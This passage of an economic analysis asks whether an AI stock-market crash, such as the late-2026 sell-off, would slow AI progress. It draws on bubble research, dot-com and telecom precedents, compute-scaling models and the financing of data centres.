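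AI shares could collapse even if AI developers came through a plateau in decent shape. The AI companies that dominate the stock market are mostly chipmakers, cloud companies and equipment suppliers, which are the companies a plateau would hurt. The developer Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026.

### How often steep rises end in a crash

Economists have argued for decades about whether anyone can recognise a bubble before it bursts. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on asset prices, thinks nobody has found a reliable way to do it. He argues that people remember the booms that collapsed and forget the ones that kept going, and that on average, shares that have risen steeply don't do unusually badly afterwards.

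Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on American industries, using share prices from 1926 to 2014. They used two definitions:

- An industry has a run-up if its shares return at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and after subtracting the market's return. The shares must also have returned at least 50% over five years, which excludes industries that are only recovering from a slump.
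- A crash is a fall of at least 40% from a peak at some point in the two years after the run-up is first visible.

The researchers found 40 run-ups, 21 of which ended in a crash. They then repeated the analysis on sectors in other countries and with different thresholds for the rise.

| Rise over two years | Crashed within two years, US | Crashed within two years, abroad |
|---|---|---|
| All periods | 14% | 24% |
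| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. After a 100% run-up, the average industry gained 7% over the next year and nothing over two years. Those that didn't crash gained 46% over two years. Even those that did crash usually rose further before peaking, by an average of 30%, so an investor who spotted the bubble and immediately bet against it could have lost a lot of money. The crashes were usually sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

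Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't. Crashes were more common when prices had become more volatile, companies had sold a lot of new shares, the rise had been getting steeper, and newer companies' shares had risen the most. In the United States, growth in the industry's sales made no difference, which weakens the argument that AI companies' soaring revenue proves there is no bubble.

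Richardson (2018) objected, in slides on the study, that steep falls also predict later crashes, as steep rises do. Both may simply be signs that an industry has become volatile, which makes a 40% drop more likely whether or not there was a bubble. Greenwood and colleagues had checked for this. Controlling for past volatility weakened their result only modestly, and very steep rises did not make a further boom more likely, as they should have if volatility were the only cause. Richardson's objection that the sample is small is harder to answer. Four of the 40 run-ups belong to the dot-com boom and several more to 1929, so the number of separate cases is well below 40.

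AI shares may not meet the definition of a run-up. The seven companies in Furman's comparison more than tripled in value after the launch of ChatGPT, while the rest of the market rose by about half, but that took almost four years. Chipmakers alone might qualify. If they did, their chance of a 40% fall within two years would be about even, based on past run-ups. That figure covers falls from any cause, so it doesn't show how much a plateau would add to the risk, and it suggests that AI shares could easily crash without one. A fall that reversed after a few months would also count in the study, but not as a crash in this scenario.

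### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares alarmed investors in the last quarter of 2026. The S&P 500, which tracks 500 large American companies, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, reached records on 6 October. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which is less exposed to AI, had peaked on 5 August, so the date of the market's peak depends on the index.

Shares first fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. An index of semiconductor shares dropped as much as 11.2% during the day, and companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Share prices recovered a little the following week, then fell much harder. In the week ending 20 November the S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the Nasdaq 10%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). That left the Nasdaq 18% below its record.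 CNN puts the loss since the peak at roughly $8.7 trillion.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that week, at $83 each. They briefly traded as high as $115 on the first day. By 24 November they had dropped below $83, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the market back* (2026).

The losses differed a good deal by type of company. The table gives the daily change on four bad days. The figures for 5 November and 4 December are from partway through trading.

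| Company | Business | 5 Nov | 16 Nov | 24 Nov | 4 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI chips | −12% | −6.1% | −11.8% | −11.7% |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −9% | −4.1% | −5.9% | −8.3% |
| GE Vernova | Makes power equipment | −6% | −4.9% | −4.8% | no figure |
| Anthropic | Develops models | not listed | not listed | −6.5% | −1.6% |

Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses outside AI, lost only 2.5% and 2% on 5 November. The losses were largest for the indebted chip-renter, and their order is roughly what one would expect if investors' main fear was a fall in data-centre spending. Anthropic has not been listed long enough for its share price to reveal much about developers.

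Prices then rebounded. The Nasdaq gained 6.7% in the week to 27 November, and the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/27/2026* (2026). Both still had their worst November since 2008, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 30* (2026), although the Nasdaq lost only about 4% over the month. Nvidia's shares were about 37% below their October record on 30 November, while Anthropic's had climbed back to nearly $100, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026).

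On 4 December AI shares dropped again, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. The Nasdaq lost 2.4% and the semiconductor index 6.4%, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off*. The Nasdaq closed about 12% below its October record.

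### Whether a stall in capabilities caused it

News reports gave four main reasons for the fall, none of which was a stall in capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models in November that took them to the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, shortly before the worst week for AI shares.

Rising interest rates probably caused much of the damage. In September the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time in more than three years, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. Government bond yields kept climbing, and the ten-year yield reached about 5.16% on 13 November. A fund manager quoted in RTTNews' *Nasdaq, S&amp;P 500 Close In The Red But Dow Posts Modest Gain* (2026) said this most hurt expensive shares that depend on earnings far in the future, as the valuation formula implies.

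The next fear was political. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections after promising to regulate AI more tightly and slow the buildout of data centres. They also won the governorship of Texas, one of the states where companies are building the most data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Losing that capacity would slow AI progress by causing a shortage of compute, so this fear does concern the pace of progress. But governments would be imposing the limit in the future, and the technology itself could still be improving.

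Nvidia also had a leadership crisis. Huang resigned as chief executive in mid-November, and the company lost $735 billion in market value within days, according to AP's *Stocks tumble on Wall Street as Nvidia leads another sell-off*. When Nvidia announced on 23 November that Huang would return, its shares rose 31.5% in a day, so a good part of the earlier loss must have come from investors' concern about who was running the company. The crisis mattered to other companies because Nvidia's cash had helped much of the industry grow.

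The remaining reason, doubt about whether AI will earn enough to justify the spending, comes closest to the scenario. People can doubt this because they think the models will stop improving, or because they expect the models to improve but customers to get most of the value. The news reports don't distinguish between these explanations. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, so present earnings weren't the problem there.

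OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than in September and about 20% below its target for the quarter. This looks at first like the beginning of the chain from a plateau to a crash, and the Journal's sources largely blamed a weak start for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2. But the model had roughly tied the record for ability, and it came out only in mid-November, so its weak start can't explain why revenue was flat in October. OpenAI replied that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, which ended before the slowdown began.

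A better explanation may be that customers moved to competitors. OpenAI's share of spending on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, reportedly fell from about 60% in September to the mid-30s in November. *Nvidia-Aktie bricht ein* (2026) cites a commentator who thinks OpenAI lost business to rivals such as Anthropic while overall demand for AI did not fall. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, so the figures may exaggerate the shift. OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut prices on some models.

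If that explanation is right, OpenAI's autumn shows on a small scale what a plateau might do to every developer. OpenAI and its main rival both had models as good as anybody's, and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing. Investors noticed, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, which had originally hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, was now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic seems to have gained what OpenAI lost, but in a plateau with free models nearly as good as the best, the lost revenue might not go to any developer.

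As of early December 2026, the fall in share prices had not yet become the crash that the scenario requires. Two months was too short to call the fall lasting, and investment was still rising. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion in the one before. But companies order chips so far ahead that a decision made in November to cut spending might not appear in Nvidia's sales until well into 2027.

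## How far the dot-com bust is a guide

The dot-com bust is the usual precedent for an AI crash. It shows that investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, but it fits the rest of the forecast poorly, because the internet was still improving when share prices collapsed in 2000 and kept growing throughout the bust.

### The boom and the bust

The Nasdaq Composite first closed above 1,000 in July 1995 and peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000, after doubling in less than 14 months. Around then, its companies were priced at about 200 times their yearly earnings. The index had lost 78% by October 2002 and didn't close above its old peak until 23 April 2015. Those fifteen years don't measure how long the internet took to recover, because the 2008 financial crisis set the index back again and companies priced at 200 times earnings need many good years to justify the price.

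Rising interest rates helped end the dot-com boom, as they helped bring down AI shares in 2026. The Federal Reserve's main rate rose from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, according to *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025). Many young internet companies had almost no revenue and needed investors' money to keep going. Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days before it failed, and the online grocer Webvan also failed. Amazon and eBay survived, although Amazon lost most of its market value.

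Telecommunications companies wasted much larger sums. Congress opened their industry to more competition in 1996, and over the next five years they invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom makes sense only in light of changes in regulation and technology. AI has had no comparable deregulation.

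The companies laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre across the United States. Four years after the crash, Smith writes, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and investors in telecom bonds got back little more than a fifth of their money. Revenue at Ciena, which supplied optical equipment, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, had briefly been the world's most valuable company, at more than $550 billion. Its shares lost over 85% and passed their old peak only in December 2025, according to Thanh Niên's *Cổ phiếu AI lao dốc, liệu 'bong bóng dot-com' có quay lại?* (2026).

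### Why the telecom companies built too much

WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year, when it was really doubling about once a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko pointed out in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002) that anyone could have seen something was wrong. An executive at UUNET, WorldCom's internet business, had said that its network grew tenfold every year. If that were true, given the network's size in 1997, the whole national network of 1994 would have had the capacity of a single fast link five miles long.

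The builders also applied the internet's growth rate to all long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of long-distance capacity. Private company lines used 45%, growing 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45%, growing 10% a year. Over four years, total demand should therefore have grown by a factor of

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

Odlyzko estimates that actual growth up to the end of 2001 was around fourfold. If WorldCom's rate had been right, growth would have been about 2,500-fold.

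Over those four years the length of fibre in the ground grew fivefold, which alone would have been about right. But new equipment could send many colours of light down one fibre, which raised the amount each fibre could carry a hundredfold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Most of the glut therefore came from technical progress, which is nearly the opposite of what the AI forecast describes. AI data centres could likewise stand idle while AI improves as fast as ever, if developers cut the computing needed for each task faster than customers find new tasks.

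According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001), the telecom crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded demand. Traffic was still doubling every year, but that was ruinous for companies that had planned for much faster growth. AI investors might be just as vulnerable if progress is good but they have paid for something spectacular. Such a crash would require no more than a slowdown in AI progress, and might happen without one.

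### How the internet recovered

Odlyzko estimates that the main American internet networks carried between 10,000 and 16,000 terabytes of data a month in December 1999, and between 80,000 and 140,000 in December 2002. Traffic grew roughly eightfold while the Nasdaq lost about two thirds of its value. In *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, Odlyzko (2002) concluded that "The Internet is growing vigorously, but spending isn't". Telecom companies struggled to raise money in those years, but people using the internet would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

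The unused long-distance fibre helped the internet grow after the bust, but it often gets too much credit. Long-distance transport was already a small part of the cost of the internet. At 2002 prices, carrying a broadband household's data over the long-distance networks cost about $3 a month. The expensive part was connecting each home, which the unused fibre didn't do.

Broadband was therefore at least as important. In 2002 the United States had at most 15 million broadband subscribers. In Odlyzko's generous upper estimates, each generated 20 times as much traffic as a dial-up user. As more households switched, businesses could offer services that dial-up was too slow for. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007. Google, meanwhile, had made search profitable by selling advertisements next to the results. Smartphones then let people use the internet on the move. The internet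 had about 40 million users in 1995 and around 3 billion by 2015.

Few people foresaw which services would use up the spare capacity. The Los Angeles Times' *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom*, from February 2002, was right that broadband would revive the industry. But Odlyzko, who had been right about traffic when the industry was wrong, expected people to download files instead of streaming video. He also thought internet costs posed no threat to Blockbuster, the video-rental chain that went bankrupt in 2010.

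None of this required a new scientific idea. Home broadband was on sale before the crash, and the new businesses mostly found better uses for existing technology. Smartphones are the best candidate for a breakthrough, but Apple didn't release the iPhone until 2007, and internet traffic had kept growing until then, so there was nothing for a breakthrough to restart.

The dot-com bust is therefore good evidence that a useful technology can have a bubble, but it doesn't support the idea of a plateau followed by a breakthrough. The economist Jared Bernstein notes in econjared's *AI Bubble Update* that investors also built too much capacity for railways and electricity.

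### Share falls in 2000 and 2026

On 22 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal columnist James Mackintosh compared seven technology companies that had been through both episodes. The table, from Mint's reprint of the column, *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026), shows how far each company's shares had fallen from their high for the year.

| Company | Fall by the end of 2000 | Fall by late November 2026 |
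|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026, but these companies are not a representative sample. All of them survived the dot-com bust, so the table leaves out the companies whose shares became worthless. Most of them also make chips or other equipment, the kind of AI business whose shares had fallen furthest in 2026. The Nasdaq lost about half its value between its peak and the end of 2000, compared with 18% in 2026 by the time of the column. The column appeared the day before Jensen Huang's return lifted Nvidia's shares.

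The falls in the S&P 500, which covers more than technology, were closer in size, at nearly 15% in 2000 and 12% in 2026. Both times, investors moved money into other kinds of company. Utilities and makers of household goods gained more than 40% during the 2000 sell-off.

The comparison is more worrying as a reminder of how a long crash begins. Cisco's shares had halved by the end of 2000, and they halved again in the first three months of 2001. Krugman (2026) notes in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that the dot-com bust came in stages, the first roughly as big as the fall in AI shares so far. The bust also contributed to a recession in 2001, which dragged down companies that had nothing to do with the internet. The American economy still looked healthy in late November 2026, which Mint treats as a big difference "so far". Mackintosh thought that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers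 had burst, and that it was impossible to know whether a larger one was bursting too.

### Whether AI's revenues make the comparison misleading

The usual objection to the comparison is that AI companies have large sales. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was only $1.3 billion, according to Kiplinger's *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check* (2026). Dot-com companies such as Pets.com had nothing like those sales. The financial journalist Allan Sloan, quoted in The Week's *Is the AI bubble deflating?*, made a related point well before the sell-off of autumn 2026. He wrote that the market of the AI boom "isn't remotely like" the dot-com one, when technology shares were "insanely priced".

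Price-to-earnings ratios support Sloan's view. In October 2025 the ratio for technology shares was 56% of its level at the dot-com peak, according to Oxford Economics figures cited by Thanh Niên. The ratio has since fallen a lot for some companies. By late November 2026 Nvidia shares traded at 9.8 times the company's expected earnings for the next year, down from 25 times in January, according to Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* (2026).

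Sceptics answer that the earnings themselves may be a bubble. According to Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?*, a cut in cloud companies' spending would bring down chipmakers' profits and share prices together. Ciena's revenue fell by about 80% in the telecom bust. If Nvidia's profits fell as much, a share price of 9.8 times earnings would equal 49 times the reduced earnings.

Measures that don't rely on a single year's profits make the market look much more expensive. The Shiller ratio divides share prices by average earnings over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. It rose above 40 in November 2025, close to the record of 44.19 from December 1999, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. Krugman found that at the end of September 2026, the total value of American shares relative to GDP was well above its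 dot-com peak. Both measures can mislead if profits have risen permanently, so they don't settle whether shares are overpriced, but they show how much the answer depends on profits lasting.

The revenue argument works well against comparisons with Pets.com but poorly against comparisons with the telecom companies, which had plenty of customers. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2002 that the telecom industry's revenues had more than doubled in four years. The companies failed because they had borrowed to build for demand that didn't come, and competition kept their prices low. Krugman makes a similar point about the leading AI companies. Investors have valued them as future Microsofts, but he says that with cheap Chinese models close behind, they might instead be "future WorldComs".

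It matters more, then, whether companies are building too many data centres. AI companies say they can't get enough computing power, but a prominent telecom analyst also predicted during the dot-com boom that bandwidth would be "chronically scarce". Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights expects a glut. DeVries estimates from utilities' announcements that data-centre operators have committed to 171 gigawatts of new computing capacity, while forecasts of the extra demand by 2030 average 83 gigawatts.

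That would be about twice as much as customers need, a serious mistake but a far smaller one than in telecoms, where potential capacity had outgrown demand by a factor of about 125. The operators may also cancel some of those 171 gigawatts before spending much on them. Even a modest glut could hurt, though, because AI needs roughly $3 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn an ordinary return, according to an estimate by The Economist cited in Kiplinger.

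### Debt and concentration

AI's biggest builders are much safer borrowers than the telecom companies were. If their data centres became worthless, Amazon would still have its shop and Alphabet would still have its advertising, whereas Global Crossing had little besides its cables. According to *Frontier tech in a bubble wrap* in The New Indian Express, Morgan Stanley estimated that building AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2028 would cost $2.9 trillion. About half would come from large technology companies' own cash, $800 billion from private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), and only $200 billion from corporate bonds.

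The estimate for bonds already looks far too low. The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Those companies have also promised future payments that don't appear as debt in their accounts, such as leases and guarantees for other companies' data centres. The Bank puts the total of their debts and these promises at over $4 trillion, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026). The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) quotes the Bank calling AI financing "complex, circular and opaque". So the resemblance to the telecom boom is growing, though it is still strongest among the smaller companies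 that borrow to rent out chips.

The stock market is also more concentrated than it was in 2000. The ten largest companies made up nearly 41% of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the dot-com peak, Thanh Niên reports. Just before the autumn sell-off, AI-related companies made up almost half of the index. If half of an index falls by 78%, as the Nasdaq did, the index loses 39% even if every other share holds its value. Large, profitable companies are less likely to fall that far, but an investor in an ordinary index fund is more exposed to AI than one in 2000 was to the internet.

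### How long the assets last

Fibre lasts for decades, so the telecom companies' excess capacity eventually became useful to someone. If demand doubles every year, it takes about seven years to catch up with capacity that is 125 times too large. Fibre is still useful after that long, but AI chips aren't, because newer chips soon do the same work with much less electricity. Kiplinger reports that cloud companies used to assume in their accounts that servers and networking equipment would last three or four years, and that critics accuse them of stretching this to five or six to make profits look better. An AI bust would leave behind buildings and power connections that stay useful for a long time, but much of the money has gone into chips, which become outdated much sooner.

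This difference matters less if the AI glut is small. If demand doubles every year, it would catch up with twice the necessary capacity in about a year, when most of the chips would still be worth running. Short chip lives also help suppliers, because customers have to buy again sooner. In 2002 Odlyzko thought the gluts in optical and routing equipment were less severe than the fibre glut, partly because the equipment was going out of date.

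A crash could slow AI progress much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI depends more on continued spending to improve. After 2000, people could send far more data over fibre that was already in the ground, even though investors had stopped paying for more. Developers could likewise keep running existing AI models on existing chips after a crash, but to make better models they would have to keep paying for research and new training runs.

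## What a crash would do to the pace of AI research

A crash could slow AI progress even if the technology had years of improvement left, and people might then mistake the slowdown for the plateau they had been expecting. The size of the slowdown would depend on how heavily progress relies on growing budgets and how far budgets fell.

### Progress in proportion to compute

The clearest attempt at a number came in November 2025 from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin by treating METR's time horizon, Y, as a function of training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, A:

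Y = F(A · C)

Algorithms that are twice as efficient therefore help as much as twice the compute. The next formula describes how fast the algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. The formula leaves out researchers because it assumes that chips, not people, limit research. If E grows steadily, A soon grows at a steady rate, λ/β times that of E.

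If training and experimental compute grow together, the two formulas combine into

growth of Y = k · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where k is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, and growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. Both time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, from which Whitfill and colleagues infer that k is constant. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

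Suppose that compute has been growing fourfold a year and a crash cuts its logarithmic growth rate to a third. Compute then grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year (the cube root of four). If growth in the time horizon slows in proportion, a horizon that used to double every seven months takes 21 months to double. Over three years, the horizon grows about threefold instead of 35-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. The model then projects that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the simple trend implies. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it has to happen in the slow period. These delays follow from the spending OpenAI hoped for, even without a crash.

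### How far to trust the model

Two quantities that both grow steadily will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Compute also never slumped between 2019 and 2025, so the historical data can't show what a slump would do. The causal claim therefore rests mostly on the model's assumptions.

Whitfill and colleagues did test one of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with similar algorithms but very different amounts of compute. If k is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. That rose to 95% after a correction for Llama's less efficient use of compute at some sizes, which results from training every size on the same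 text. The data are fairly rough, since the researchers estimated Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and ran METR's tasks on Llama less carefully than METR usually does.

The largest models also gained a little less than the line predicts. If we allow for this, a slowdown in compute would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

The experiment does not show whether better algorithms depend on growing compute. By the paper's figures, about half of the growth in time horizons comes through better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace during the crash in the example above, the doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months instead of 21.

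The gloomier assumption has some independent support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so growing budgets produced further measured gains from the same two ideas. If that is right, a freeze in compute would stop a good part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress. But the estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models.

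Leaving people out of the formula matters less. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. A crash would presumably also slow hiring.

### If AI does more of the research

Leaving out AI systems that do research could be a much bigger mistake. In the model, only compute drives algorithmic progress, so a million AI researchers would add nothing unless somebody also bought more chips. This rules out a feedback loop in which better AI systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, all on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a loop takes over, if it ever does. After that, a crash might have little effect on the pace of AI research.

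In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would speed up without any growth in compute or staff if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, research productivity would grow 3.3-fold a year at 9% a point and sevenfold at 15%.

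Below the threshold, AI's help would soften a crash but couldn't replace the missing growth in compute, and each year's progress on fixed resources would be smaller than the last. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether more research labour, human or artificial, can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that labour substituted well for compute in one version of its analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments frontier research needs.

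In its assessment of Anthropic, METR credited most of the company's recent acceleration to AI's help with research, not to faster growth in training compute, which is a reason to doubt strict proportionality. Anthropic may also have been running more experiments, so the assessment doesn't refute the model. Still, a crash in 2027 would probably slow progress less than a model fitted to the years before 2025 implies.

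### How much compute would still arrive

A fall in share prices slows AI research only if companies then buy fewer new chips. Even then, total computing power keeps growing, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The table combines these estimates with the proportional model to show the three years after a change in spending.

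| Yearly spending on chips | Computing power after three years | Doubling time of time horizon | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising as before | 27 times | 7 months | 14 |
| Stays flat | 4.5 times | 15 months | 6 |
| Halves | 2.7 times | 23 months | 4 |
| Falls by 80% | 1.7 times | 44 months | 2 |

The calculation leaves out worn-out chips, which would be few at first because most of the stock is new. It also assumes that frontier developers keep the same share of the total. Only the last row comes close to a plateau.

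Even that row probably exaggerates the early damage, because researchers could keep running experiments on the chips they had. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year and compute then stopped growing altogether, the second formula with β equal to 1 implies that algorithms would become about four times as efficient over the next three years, instead of 27 times. Those algorithmic gains alone would add roughly four ECI points in the first year, two in the second and one and a half in the third.

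An 80% cut in spending looks unlikely because the builders generate most of the money themselves. The rating agency Moody's expects six companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, to spend more than $800 billion on capital investment in 2026. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), they generated $644 billion in cash after paying dividends in the year to June. If nobody lent to them and they spent all of that cash on building, their spending would fall by about a fifth. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), the first five of these companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Without outside money, they would have spent about 14% less.

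The big cloud companies might not want to spend all their cash, though. Some of it comes from renting computing to AI companies, and that income would shrink in a crash. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. A chief executive whose company's shares have halved might find it hard to ignore investors' views on spending.

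Existing contracts would slow any cut in AI spending. Key4biz reports that in mid-2026 the five largest builders had about $2.8 trillion of commitments, mostly outside Moody's measure of their debt, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet started. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors have committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They pay in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027.

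That analysis concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, which now looks right only for strong borrowers. The riskiest slice of the Anthropic deal paid 8.5% interest. By late November, CoreWeave's bonds were yielding almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), and few businesses can build anything profitably when they borrow at that rate.

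### What happens to the chips and staff of failed companies

Many of the indebted neoclouds may well go bankrupt. Industry executives expect only seven to ten of several hundred to survive, and the research firm Gartner expects 80% to disappear by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. Elon Musk has warned that lenders have almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. His company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds, according to Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns*, and would gain if customers left them.

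A bankruptcy changes who owns the chips without destroying them. Creditors lose money every month that the chips sit idle, so they'd accept any rent that more than covered electricity and upkeep. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) expects lenders to write chips down like old inventory, while sites that already have power and grid connections hold their value. Feeley also expects financially strong companies to buy both at a discount. Under the Anthropic deal, if Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold.

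Frontier developers could gain a lot of compute this way. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore grow for a year or two by taking over other people's chips, even if factories made no new ones. Some compute has already moved from a weaker developer to a stronger one without any bankruptcy. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

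Idle chips would help only to a limited extent. Developers can absorb them only once, and the chips get older every year. A half-finished data centre provides no compute until somebody pays to complete it. Chips scattered across many small sites would suit experiments and answering customers' questions better than a huge training run.

Staff are easier to move than data centres. If a leading developer failed, Google or another survivor could hire most of its best researchers within weeks, and they would bring their knowledge of how to train frontier models. Breaking up teams would still slow research somewhat. A crash would do longer-lasting harm by keeping new people from joining the field. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, a rate unlikely to continue in a slump.

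### Who would keep paying

Alphabet seems the most likely of the big companies to carry on through a crash, because it has its own chips, a frontier model and an enormous advertising business. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised its 2026 capital-spending forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion and said the figure would rise "significantly" in 2027. OpenAI also has some protection, since it says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. OpenAI's president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If all of the $130 billion were available, it would cover compute spending at that rate for more than two and a half years without any revenue.

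Governments might also step in. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley’s AI investment bubble bursts?* suggests that authoritarian states could sustain the pursuit of advanced AI after private money runs out, and Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that China could benefit in the long term. No government is likely to replace private spending on the present scale, but the United States or China could easily afford to fund one frontier developer at $50 billion a year. Washington might do so if China appeared to be pulling ahead, although the new majority in Congress won its seats promising to slow the buildout.

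### The missing growth

Cheap chips, rich surviving companies and government money would all help keep compute from shrinking. But the recent pace of progress has depended on compute multiplying every year, and none of these could sustain that growth for long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. Another 90-fold increase would take it to $3.6 trillion a year. Even enthusiastic investors might refuse to fund that, and investors who had just lost half their money would refuse.

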